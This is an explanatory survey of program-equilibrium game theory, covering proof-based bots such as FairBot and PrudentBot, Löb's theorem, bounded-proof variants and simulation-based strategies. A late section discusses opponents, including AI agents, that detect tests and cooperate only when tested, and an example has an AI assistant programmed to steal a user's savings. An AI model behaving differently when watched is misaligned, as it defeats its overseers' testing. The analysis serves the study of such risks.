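A programmer can encode any text as a number, including a program's code. The statement "program A cooperates when it receives program B's code" then becomes a statement about whole numbers, which may be provable from the axioms of arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard list of such axioms. A program can check mechanically whether a text is a valid proof, so it can search for a proof by checking all possible texts in order.

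FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it:

```
program FairBot(opponents_source):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Like CliqueBot, FairBot needs a copy of its own text and can get it in the same way. FairBot can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, because CooperateBot has only one line, so both cooperate and get 2. No proof exists that DefectBot will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it.

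FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate and FairBot's player never gets −1.

This guarantee fails if the proof system is unsound. If FairBot used PA plus the false axiom that PA contains a contradiction, the opponent could submit a program that cooperates if PA contains a contradiction and defects otherwise. That program always defects, but FairBot would prove that the program cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate and get −1.

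### FairBot against itself

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates. Neither program is instructed to go first. It seems that any such proof would have to describe another proof, which would have to describe another, without end, and that both searches must fail.

Most people who meet the problem reason this way. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports on talks given to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. Given five minutes to discuss the problem, about 95% predicted that a version of FairBot with a limited search would defect against itself.

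The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished 2012 draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Proofs are texts, so a programmer can encode them as numbers too, and PA can express statements about what PA proves. Let □φ stand for the statement "PA proves φ", and let PA ⊢ φ mean that PA does prove φ. Löb's theorem is then:

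```
If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.
```

In words, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrated this with a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only for statements φ that it also proves. This is surprising because a proof is supposed to establish that something is true, so one might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ. When φ is "0 = 1", □φ → φ amounts to the statement that PA is consistent, and if PA proved that, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

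The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent, in PA, to "if PA proves Ψ, then φ". Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The argument then has four steps:

1. If PA proves Ψ, it also proves that it does so, because checking a proof is mechanical. From Ψ and □Ψ together, φ follows. So if Ψ is provable, φ is provable too.
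2. PA can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves □Ψ → □φ. With the assumption □φ → φ, it follows that □Ψ → φ.
3. But □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since PA proves Ψ, it also proves □Ψ, and with □Ψ → φ it proves φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The two programs may have different texts. Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation as follows:

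```
PA ⊢ □B → A  and  □A → B              (from the two programs)
PA ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B)          (combining the two)
PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B)         (a proof of both proves each)
PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B)           (from the two lines above)
PA ⊢ A and B                          (Löb's theorem)
```

PA therefore proves that each FairBot cooperates. Each program finds its proof and cooperates, so each player gets 2. The proof is finite because the self-reference in Ψ replaces the endless series of proofs about proofs.

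*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so a player who submits some other program cannot get 3. The most that player can get is 2, which FairBot already earns.

FairBots can cooperate with each other even if their source code differs. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard's CliqueBot, written in BASIC, and McAfee's, written in mathematical notation, would have defected against each other, whereas FairBots written in those two languages would cooperate. The two FairBots can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems have enough in common for the argument above to work in both.

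### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot but could get 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot always cooperates. By Binmore's standard, a rational player should defect against it.

Barasz and colleagues dispute that cooperating with such a trusting opponent is a virtue. Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, this can be a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

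Sparing CooperateBots can also harm cooperation among other players. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots earn 2 like everyone else, so they can become common by chance. DefectBots can then exploit them, much as defectors exploit unconditional helpers in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

PrudentBot avoids this problem by defecting against CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. Since both of them cooperate with PrudentBot, it needs another way to tell them apart, so it also checks how the opponent would treat DefectBot:

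```
program PrudentBot(opponents_source):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PrudentBot checks whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot passes this check, but CooperateBot fails it, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3. Danielson's reciprocal cooperators similarly checked whether the other player would respond to defection by defecting.

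PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that. Showing that FairBot's search fails therefore requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. PA+1 can show that the search fails, because PA proves that DefectBot defects and would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates.

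If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would never prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would defect against its own copies for the same reason. When PrudentBot uses PA+1 for the check on DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, and Löb's theorem then leads to cooperation, as it does between two FairBots. PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, since it never cooperates without a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates.

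These are the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If each program played all five once, including a copy of itself, PrudentBot would earn 7, FairBot 6, CliqueBot 5, DefectBot 3 and CooperateBot 1. CliqueBot is the only opponent against which another program in the table does better than PrudentBot, and that program is CliqueBot itself.

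### Behaviour, not wording

FairBot and PrudentBot need the opponent's source code, but they use it only to find out how the opponent behaves. Barasz and colleagues define a class of such programs, called modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what it can prove about how the opponent treats it and certain simpler programs. If PA proves that two opponents make the same moves against everyone, a modal agent treats them alike, even if their source code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with an equivalent program whose source code is different.

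FairBot uses the same kind of information as Mirror but avoids the ambiguity that arises when two Mirrors meet. Its move depends on whether the opponent's cooperation is provable, and Barasz and colleagues show that this always gives a definite result when modal agents play each other.

PrudentBot also uses a fact about how the opponent treats another agent. Barasz and colleagues prove that it needs such a fact to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. The agent cannot distinguish the two, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

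JustBot cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with FairBot. It makes the same moves as FairBot against everyone, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot. JustBot cooperates because it proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, while the program defects because JustBot's text is different.

### Calculating the result without a proof search

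Barasz and colleagues also wrote a program that works out the result of a match between modal agents without searching for proofs. It uses Kripke semantics, a method from logic that people can carry out by hand for simple agents.

At step 0, count every statement as provable. At each later step, count a statement as provable in PA if it was true at all earlier steps. For PA+1, ignore step 0. The move on which a program eventually settles is its actual move. The table shows the first program's moves in four matches:

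| Match | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The first row also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at step 0, so the statement "FairBot defects against DefectBot" never counts as provable in PA. The statement does count as provable in PA+1, which ignores step 0.

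### Why no program is best

No program is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues hoped that PrudentBot might still be the best modal agent in some useful sense, but they found several obstacles.

Modal agents can reward or punish arbitrary behaviour. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

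Another obstacle is that some opponents defect for too long before cooperation becomes possible. In the step-by-step calculation, a program called WaitFairBot defects up to some step K, exactly as DefectBot does. After that it cooperates only if the opponent has cooperated at every step from K onwards. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will have started defecting by step K, so it and WaitFairBot never cooperate. CooperateBot would get 2 here as well.

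Barasz and colleagues think that programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one might expect to meet. They did not find a way to make this precise. They do not conclude that intelligent players will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas, because the players would need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly an impractical amount of computation.

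### Limits on the length of proofs

As described so far, FairBot cannot run on a real computer. Against DefectBot it would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. A practical version has to stop at some point, for example after checking every proof of up to k characters. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* calls this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

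```
program DUPOC_k(opponents_source):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows "opponent(DUPOC_k) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

DUPOC defects against itself if k is too small for any relevant proof. It is not obvious that a larger k would help, because Löb's theorem puts no limit on proof length.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on a number k, such as "DUPOC_k cooperates with itself", and write □ₖ for "provable in at most k characters". If the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. DUPOC meets this condition because DUPOC_k cooperates with its copy if there is a proof of at most k characters that the copy cooperates. So two copies of DUPOC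 cooperate if k is large enough.

The argument works because the length of the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate grows much more slowly than k. The proof has to mention k, but writing k takes only about as many characters as k has digits. If k had a million digits, the proof would be far shorter than k characters.

Critch's theorem also covers programs with different code and limits. Two programs cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if both limits are high enough. Each limit must include some extra room that depends on the length of the opponent's code.

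The theorem doesn't give the threshold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding it as an open problem and suggests starting with the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate, using a weak proof system. Levine also asks whether the threshold grows only as a polynomial in the length of the programs.

Even a moderate k can be impractical, because the time needed to check all texts grows exponentially with their length. But a program may check them in any order, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* notes that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if both started with the proof that they cooperate. The difficulty is finding a search order that works for many different opponents. The paper conjectures that an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs that use better search methods.

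The limit also means that DUPOC defects against a cooperator whose code is too tangled for DUPOC to find a proof in time. This gives programmers a reason to write programs that others can easily analyse.

### Cooperating by default

DUPOC defects if it finds no proof. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", does the opposite:

```
program CUPOD_k(opponents_source):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows "opponent(CUPOD_k) = D":
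        return D
    else:
        return C
```

If k is large, two CUPODs defect against each other. This is surprising because CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC, so two CUPODs might be expected to cooperate more easily than two DUPOCs. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, whereas DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

CUPOD defects against itself because a proof that it will do so makes it defect. By Critch's theorem, such a proof exists, and both copies find it. When either program plays itself, both copies make the move that requires a proof, which is cooperation for DUPOC and defection for CUPOD.

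CUPOD is also easy to exploit when k is small. With a limit of ten characters, it cannot even prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets −1. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it would certainly find the proof and defect.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* suggests that organisations about to open their internal rules to each other first adopt a policy of cooperating once they can verify that the other side will. Otherwise, if they have been cooperating only because neither could predict the other's defection, greater openness might lead both to defect. With the policy in place, each could inspect the other's rules, and a signed statement that both will cooperate might be enough to make them do so. This assumes that people and institutions can reason about each other somewhat as these programs do, which the theorems don't establish.

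Two variants of DUPOC show that cooperation doesn't depend on the exact condition. One, called CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It cooperates with a copy of itself and with DUPOC. The other cooperates with probability q if it proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When q is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

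### DUPOC against CUPOD

The outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD was an open problem in 2022. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, with C and D swapped. This suggests, but does not prove, that they make opposite moves. If they do, the conjecture follows, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

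But the proof system might not treat C and D alike. If it encodes C as 1 and D as 0, for example, swapping the letters might make a valid proof invalid or change its length. One program's search could then succeed while the other's fails.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for a proof system in which the two moves are interchangeable. They add two symbols to PA, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length.

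The proofs also have to mention the programs, and an ordinary code number would stay the same when the symbols for C and D are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program with an expression that contains those symbols, so swapping them turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD.

DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it, while CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects against it. Swapping C and D turns each statement into the other, so if both programs have the same limit k, either both searches succeed or both fail.

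If both searches succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC would then have found a proof of the false statement that CUPOD cooperates, and a sound system has no proofs of false statements. So both searches must fail, and each program makes its default move. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1. Unlike the results that rely on Löb's theorem, this one holds for every k.

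### Checking the proofs in Lean

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues checked theirs with the proof assistant Lean, a programming language in which people write out mathematical proofs in full and a small core program checks every step. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and Anthropic's Claude AI models wrote most of the proofs. The project took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines of Lean, with 11,000 theorems and lemmas. A reader who trusts Lean and an existing library of logic needs to check only ten definitions to see what the theorems mean.

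About 96,000 of those lines deal with one step in the proof of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. A proof system has to verify its own proofs, and the verification can't be too much longer than the proof itself. Earlier work assumed that the verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough.

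They also found a mistake in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The paper says that DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, for large k, DIMCID defects against everyone. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement it is searching for, which would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects therefore exists, whatever the opponent does.

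### When the result depends on a failed search

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including pairings of a program with itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

The difficulty arises when one program has to prove that another's search fails. For example, CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that the opponent's text is CUPOD's and cooperates if it finds none. Against DUPOC the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But to cooperate in return, DUPOC must prove, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails.

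Such a proof doesn't always exist. For example, a program could search for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proven statement would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of k characters or fewer can show this.

For CupodTrollBot, the answer depends on how hard it is to prove that the proof system has no short contradictions. If it had one, every statement would have a fairly short proof, and CupodTrollBot's search might succeed. For each number n, the system can prove that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that the length of this proof must grow at least as fast as some small power of n, but they don't know whether about n characters are enough. If DUPOC can find a proof that fits within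 its limit, both programs cooperate and get 2. Otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets −1.

PrudentBot runs into the same problem when its proofs are limited in length. Duclaux and colleagues answered a question from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, whether a limited version exists, by constructing one that uses the same limit k for both of its checks. For large k it still defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. But to cooperate with DUPOC or with its own copy, it must prove that the opponent would find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If its own proof fits within k characters, PrudentBot cooperates with both and gets 2 each time; otherwise it defects against both and gets 0.

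The original PrudentBot used PA+1 for this check, but a stronger set of axioms doesn't remove the limit on proof length. If the check on DefectBot had a much higher limit than the check on the opponent's own move, the opponent would still need a short proof that PrudentBot's longer search succeeds. In their experiments on partly visible programs, Duclaux and colleagues mostly assume that the required proofs exceed the limit, and they repeat the analysis assuming that the proofs fit.

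## Running the opponent's program: 2018 to 2025

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and some programs are too complicated for such a proof. A large neural network, for example, is easy to run but hard to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that simulate their opponents. Such a program runs the opponent's code on an input of its choice and checks which move results. It never has to read the code, so an accurate copy that it could run but not read would work just as well.

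The obvious input is the simulator's own code, because that is what the opponent will receive in the match:

```
program Simulator(opponent):
    return opponent(Simulator)
```

Simulator cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It responds only to the opponent's move, so an extra space in the opponent's code does not change what it does.

### Why two simulators never finish

When two Simulators play each other, neither produces a move. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, and each run has to wait for the next one to finish. If the rules count a program that never halts as defecting, both players get 0.

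A program that uses no random numbers can't be written to stop after, say, ten levels of simulation, because a copy ten levels down receives exactly the same input as the real program. Both must do the same thing, so the copy can stop only if the real program also stops without simulating anything. Something outside the program would have to count the levels.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem by letting the program cooperate now and then without looking at its opponent. The program's full name is epsilon-GroundedFairBot, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for small numbers. Here e is the small number:

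```
program GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability e:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies meet, each run ends the chain with probability e. A chain therefore has 1/e runs on average, including the program's own run. If e is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, 19 of them simulations. About 0.6% of chains then have more than 100 runs, and the probability that a chain never ends is zero.

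The last run in the chain returns C, the run above it copies that C, and so on up to the real program. Two copies therefore always cooperate, however long their chains are. They would always defect if the last run returned D, so the programmer has to choose the right move for when the program doesn't run its opponent. FairBot, by contrast, defects by default and still cooperates with a copy of itself.

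Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. GroundedFairBot does the same in an imaginary repeated game in which only the last round counts.

### What a defector gains

Suppose an opponent cooperates with GroundedFairBot with probability c. GroundedFairBot cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise copies the opponent, so it cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)c in total. The opponent's average payoff is three times this, minus the cost of its own cooperation:

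```
3(e + (1 − e)c) − c  =  3e + (2 − 3e)c
```

If e is below 2/3, the payoff rises with c, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. With e at 0.05, an opponent that cooperates half the time averages 1.075, and one that always defects averages 0.15. At exactly 2/3, every c gives the opponent 2. Two GroundedFairBots are therefore a program equilibrium if e is at most 2/3. The players may choose different values of e, and one may choose zero, because the other program will still end the chain.

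The limit of 2/3 comes from the cost-to-benefit ratio. GroundedFairBot cooperates with certainty if the opponent does and with probability e if the opponent defects. The difference, 1 − e, must be at least 1/3 for cooperation to score at least as well as defection.

Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it cooperates 5% of the time and loses 0.05 on average. A smaller e reduces the loss but lengthens the chain. With e at 0.001, the program loses 0.001 on average to DefectBot, but two copies need 1,000 runs on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online post with a Python version of the program, also mentions that it can take a long time to run.

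Much of this computation is wasted, as Oesterheld agreed in Filan's podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. The chain passes a C from run to run without changing it. A clever compiler, which translates the program before it runs, could recognise the pattern and return C at once. It would need to find only a few such simple patterns, which is much easier than searching for proofs in general.

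### Cooperating with CooperateBot

GroundedFairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by checking how the opponent treats DefectBot, and a simulator could try the same check. It would run the opponent against DefectBot and against the simulator, and cooperate only if the opponent defects in the first run and cooperates in the second.

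However, a program that sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent also sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. With e at 0.05, a copy fails the check 5% of the time. A single failure anywhere in the chain makes every run above it defect, unless one of those runs cooperates without simulating. Two copies would therefore cooperate with probability 1/(2 − e), or only about 51% of the time. Running the check five times and using the majority result would raise this to about 98%, but would require more simulations.

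Oesterheld told Filan that cooperating with CooperateBot may not be a mistake if a knowledgeable player submitted it. Such a player might choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 if it meets the first program but loses 3 if it meets the second. Defecting brings no expected gain if each program on the list is at least a third as likely as the one before it.

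In a tournament, however, a CooperateBot is more likely to come from someone who didn't think very hard, and Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit it. The opponent's move is the same in both cases, so the right response depends on what the player believes about whoever wrote the program.

### Meeting programs that search for proofs

Oesterheld showed in 2022 that GroundedFairBot and proof-based programs usually cooperate with each other.

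DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will. GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC, so it cooperates whenever DUPOC does. A proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates would therefore make DUPOC cooperate, and then GroundedFairBot would too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate if DUPOC's limit is high enough for it to find the proof. The match also avoids a long chain of simulations, because GroundedFairBot runs DUPOC at most once and DUPOC doesn't run anything.

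CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against GroundedFairBot, it doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the implication follows directly from GroundedFairBot's code.

PrudentBot needs a small change, because GroundedFairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − e. Oesterheld's version requires proof that this probability is at least some threshold. If e is 0.05, the probability is 0.95, so both programs cooperate when the threshold is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.99, PrudentBot defects and averages 0.15, while GroundedFairBot averages −0.05.

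With a suitable threshold, any two of these four programs form an equilibrium in which both players get 2. So players who can't agree on a method can still cooperate if each picks one of the four. CliqueBot is incompatible with all of them.

### Three players and shared random numbers

GroundedFairBot works for two players because each run starts at most one other run. In a three-player game, a program might simulate both opponents, and each simulation would start two more. The simulations would then multiply faster than they end. With e at 0.05, the process would finish only about 5% of the time.

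Simulating one opponent, chosen at random, is enough in some three-player games, but not if the players have to punish whoever defected first. An opponent that defects in a simulation may have defected first or may be punishing someone else, and a single run doesn't show which.

In a 2025 paper at the AI conference AAAI, Cooper and colleagues solved this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program gets a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input and looks for the first one below e. Suppose e is 0.05 and the list begins 0.71, 0.38, 0.02. The third number is the first below 0.05, so the program treats the match as the third round of an imaginary repeated game.

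It then works out the first two rounds. For the first, it runs all the programs, including its own, on the list starting from 0.02. Because that number is below 0.05, they choose a move without simulating anything. For the second, it runs them on the list starting from 0.38, so they simulate the first round before they choose. The program then picks its real move based on both rounds.

All the simulations stop at the same number, so the process always ends. The program can also use strategies more elaborate than copying the last move, such as defecting forever after a single defection. The number of simulations still grows quickly with each round, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores its results finishes in reasonable time.

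If all the players' programs receive the same list of random numbers, they all simulate the same game. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can then sustain every outcome in the folk theorem for repeated games, including those in which the players randomise jointly, as long as each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. A program may also have private random numbers, but the others have to punish it for using them because they can't predict what it will do.

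Shared randomness requires the players to use the same public source of random numbers and the same e. This is less coordination than submitting identical texts, but more than GroundedFairBot needs. Programs with different values of e still halt when they play each other, but they no longer agree on which round they are in, and the proof no longer shows what they will do.

### Without shared random numbers

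If each program has its own list of random numbers, it can still run the others on that list. This shows what they would do with its numbers, but in the match they will use their own. Two players can each work out an internally consistent history, but the two histories may differ.

This makes it hard to punish a player who defects at random. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this only if both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

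With shared random numbers, both of the other pirates see the same defection and hire lawyers together, so the pirates can sustain 10 each. Now suppose the random numbers aren't shared, and pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, depending on a number in its list. Each of the other pirates detects this with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of whether pirate 1 actually defects, so they both hire lawyers at the same time in at most 9/16 of cases. If they do so as often as possible, pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 it gets with shared numbers. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66.

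A more sophisticated simulator can't solve this problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that only run their opponents can't sustain 10 each, although programs that compare texts can. Simulation therefore can't sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and exactly which ones it can sustain is still unknown.

The donation game avoids the problem because each player's payoff is the sum of two separate parts, the cost of their own move and the benefit of the other player's. A punishment therefore has the same effect on payoffs whether or not it coincides with the offence, and only the average frequency of punishment matters. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games whose payoffs separate in this way, even without shared randomness. For example, simulators could sustain an unequal deal in which player 1 always cooperates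 and player 2 cooperates half the time.

Timing can matter even with two players. In one of the paper's games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns $4. If player 2 keeps everything a quarter of the time, player 1 still sends the money three quarters of the time, and player 2 averages $2.25, compared with $2 if it always returned $4.

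Player 1 can prevent this by running the opponent twice and sending the money only if both runs are fair. The greedy player's average then falls to about $1.69. This works if player 2's program is a simple one that always splits fairly and doesn't run player 1's program in return, because then there is no regress and player 1's program can run the other any number of times.

### When only one player can run the other's program

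Kovařík and colleagues study one-sided simulation, in which only one player can simulate the other. In their example, a company's AI assistant might steal Alice's savings. Honest management earns Alice and the company $25,000 each, while theft costs her $100,000 and earns the company $150,000. Simulating the assistant costs her $7,000.

Without simulation, Alice walks away and both get nothing. With it, there is an equilibrium in which the company programs the assistant to steal 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. A 7% chance of losing $100,000 costs her $7,000 on average, which is the price of the simulation, so she does equally well either way. The company makes $25,000 if the assistant is honest. If it steals, the company has a one-in-six chance of making $150,000, which also averages $25,000. On average, Alice gains $16,250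 and the company $25,000.

If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times out of six, because that rate makes the company indifferent between stealing and not stealing. But the company would steal only 1% of the time, so Alice would gain more. This equilibrium disappears if the price rises above $20,000. Even at low prices there is another equilibrium, in which the company would almost certainly steal and Alice walks away without running the simulation.

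In the Prisoner's Dilemma, letting only one player simulate the other does not produce cooperation. The player who runs the simulation does best to defect whatever it shows, so the other player defects too. Both get 0, even if running the simulation does not reduce the player's payoff.

Alice's best move, in contrast, depends on what she finds. She invests if the assistant is honest and walks away if it isn't, which gives the company a reason to be honest. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation makes both players better off, as long as running it takes little enough from the simulating player's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player who runs the simulation can't be trusted either.

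That player could remove the obstacle by visibly committing to copy the simulated move, but then the knowledge would no longer be one-sided. Kovařík and colleagues rule out such commitments by assuming that the simulator always plays the best response to that move.

Simulation can also do harm. In another of their examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a business, and one of them protects the money with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money, so the first refuses to start the business. Both would be better off if simulation were too difficult to be worthwhile. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation.

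These results assume that a simulation shows the exact move, including the result of any coin toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers opponents that can randomise unpredictably. Suppose the assistant steals with a probability of just under 20%, and Alice can discover the probability but not whether it will steal this time. Investing still earns her slightly more than nothing on average, so she invests. The company makes almost $50,000, twice what it would earn honestly, and Alice's gain is smaller than the cost of the simulation.

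### What tests can miss

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs it receives. If an opponent's code contains a line that singles out one player, a tester can discover this only by running the opponent on that player's program. GroundedFairBot runs its opponent on GroundedFairBot's own program, so its test covers any line that singles it out. The problem is more serious for a program designed to check how its opponent treats other players, because there are far too many of them to try.

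Tests can also miss random behaviour, although more runs make this less likely. If a program defects 1% of the time, there is about a 37% chance that 100 independent runs will all show cooperation.

The tester also needs the program that the opponent will run in the match. As with CliqueBot, a player could provide one program for testing and run another, or change it afterwards. Some players may not want to provide a working copy, since it could reveal trade secrets or let others look for weaknesses.

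The most difficult problem is an opponent that can tell a test from the real match. In the program game, a simulated opponent receives the same kind of input as the real one, so it can't tell that it is being simulated. Real software, however, may be able to check the time, the machine it is running on or whether its messages reach anyone. Kovařík and colleagues expect that preventing AI agents from noticing such differences will become harder as the agents become more capable and the situations more complicated.

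Testing can still work if the opponent recognises only some of the tests. Suppose the opponent cooperates whenever it recognises a test and defects otherwise, including in the real match. If it recognises a share h of the tests, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)h, and the opponent's average payoff is three times that probability. With e at 0.05, deception gives the opponent a higher average payoff than honest cooperation only if h is above about 65%.

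## Tournaments between readable strategies: 2013 to 2026

Researchers who study program games usually pick both programs and then work out what happens when they play each other. In a tournament, entrants write their programs without knowing which opponents they will face, so access to an opponent's source code helps only if a program can analyse code that a stranger wrote.

### The 2013 tournament

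In July 2013, Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's source code on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Each entrant submitted one program in Scheme, a language in which a program can use a single command to run code it has received. Every program played one match against each of the others and had ten seconds to return a move. The top scorer won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

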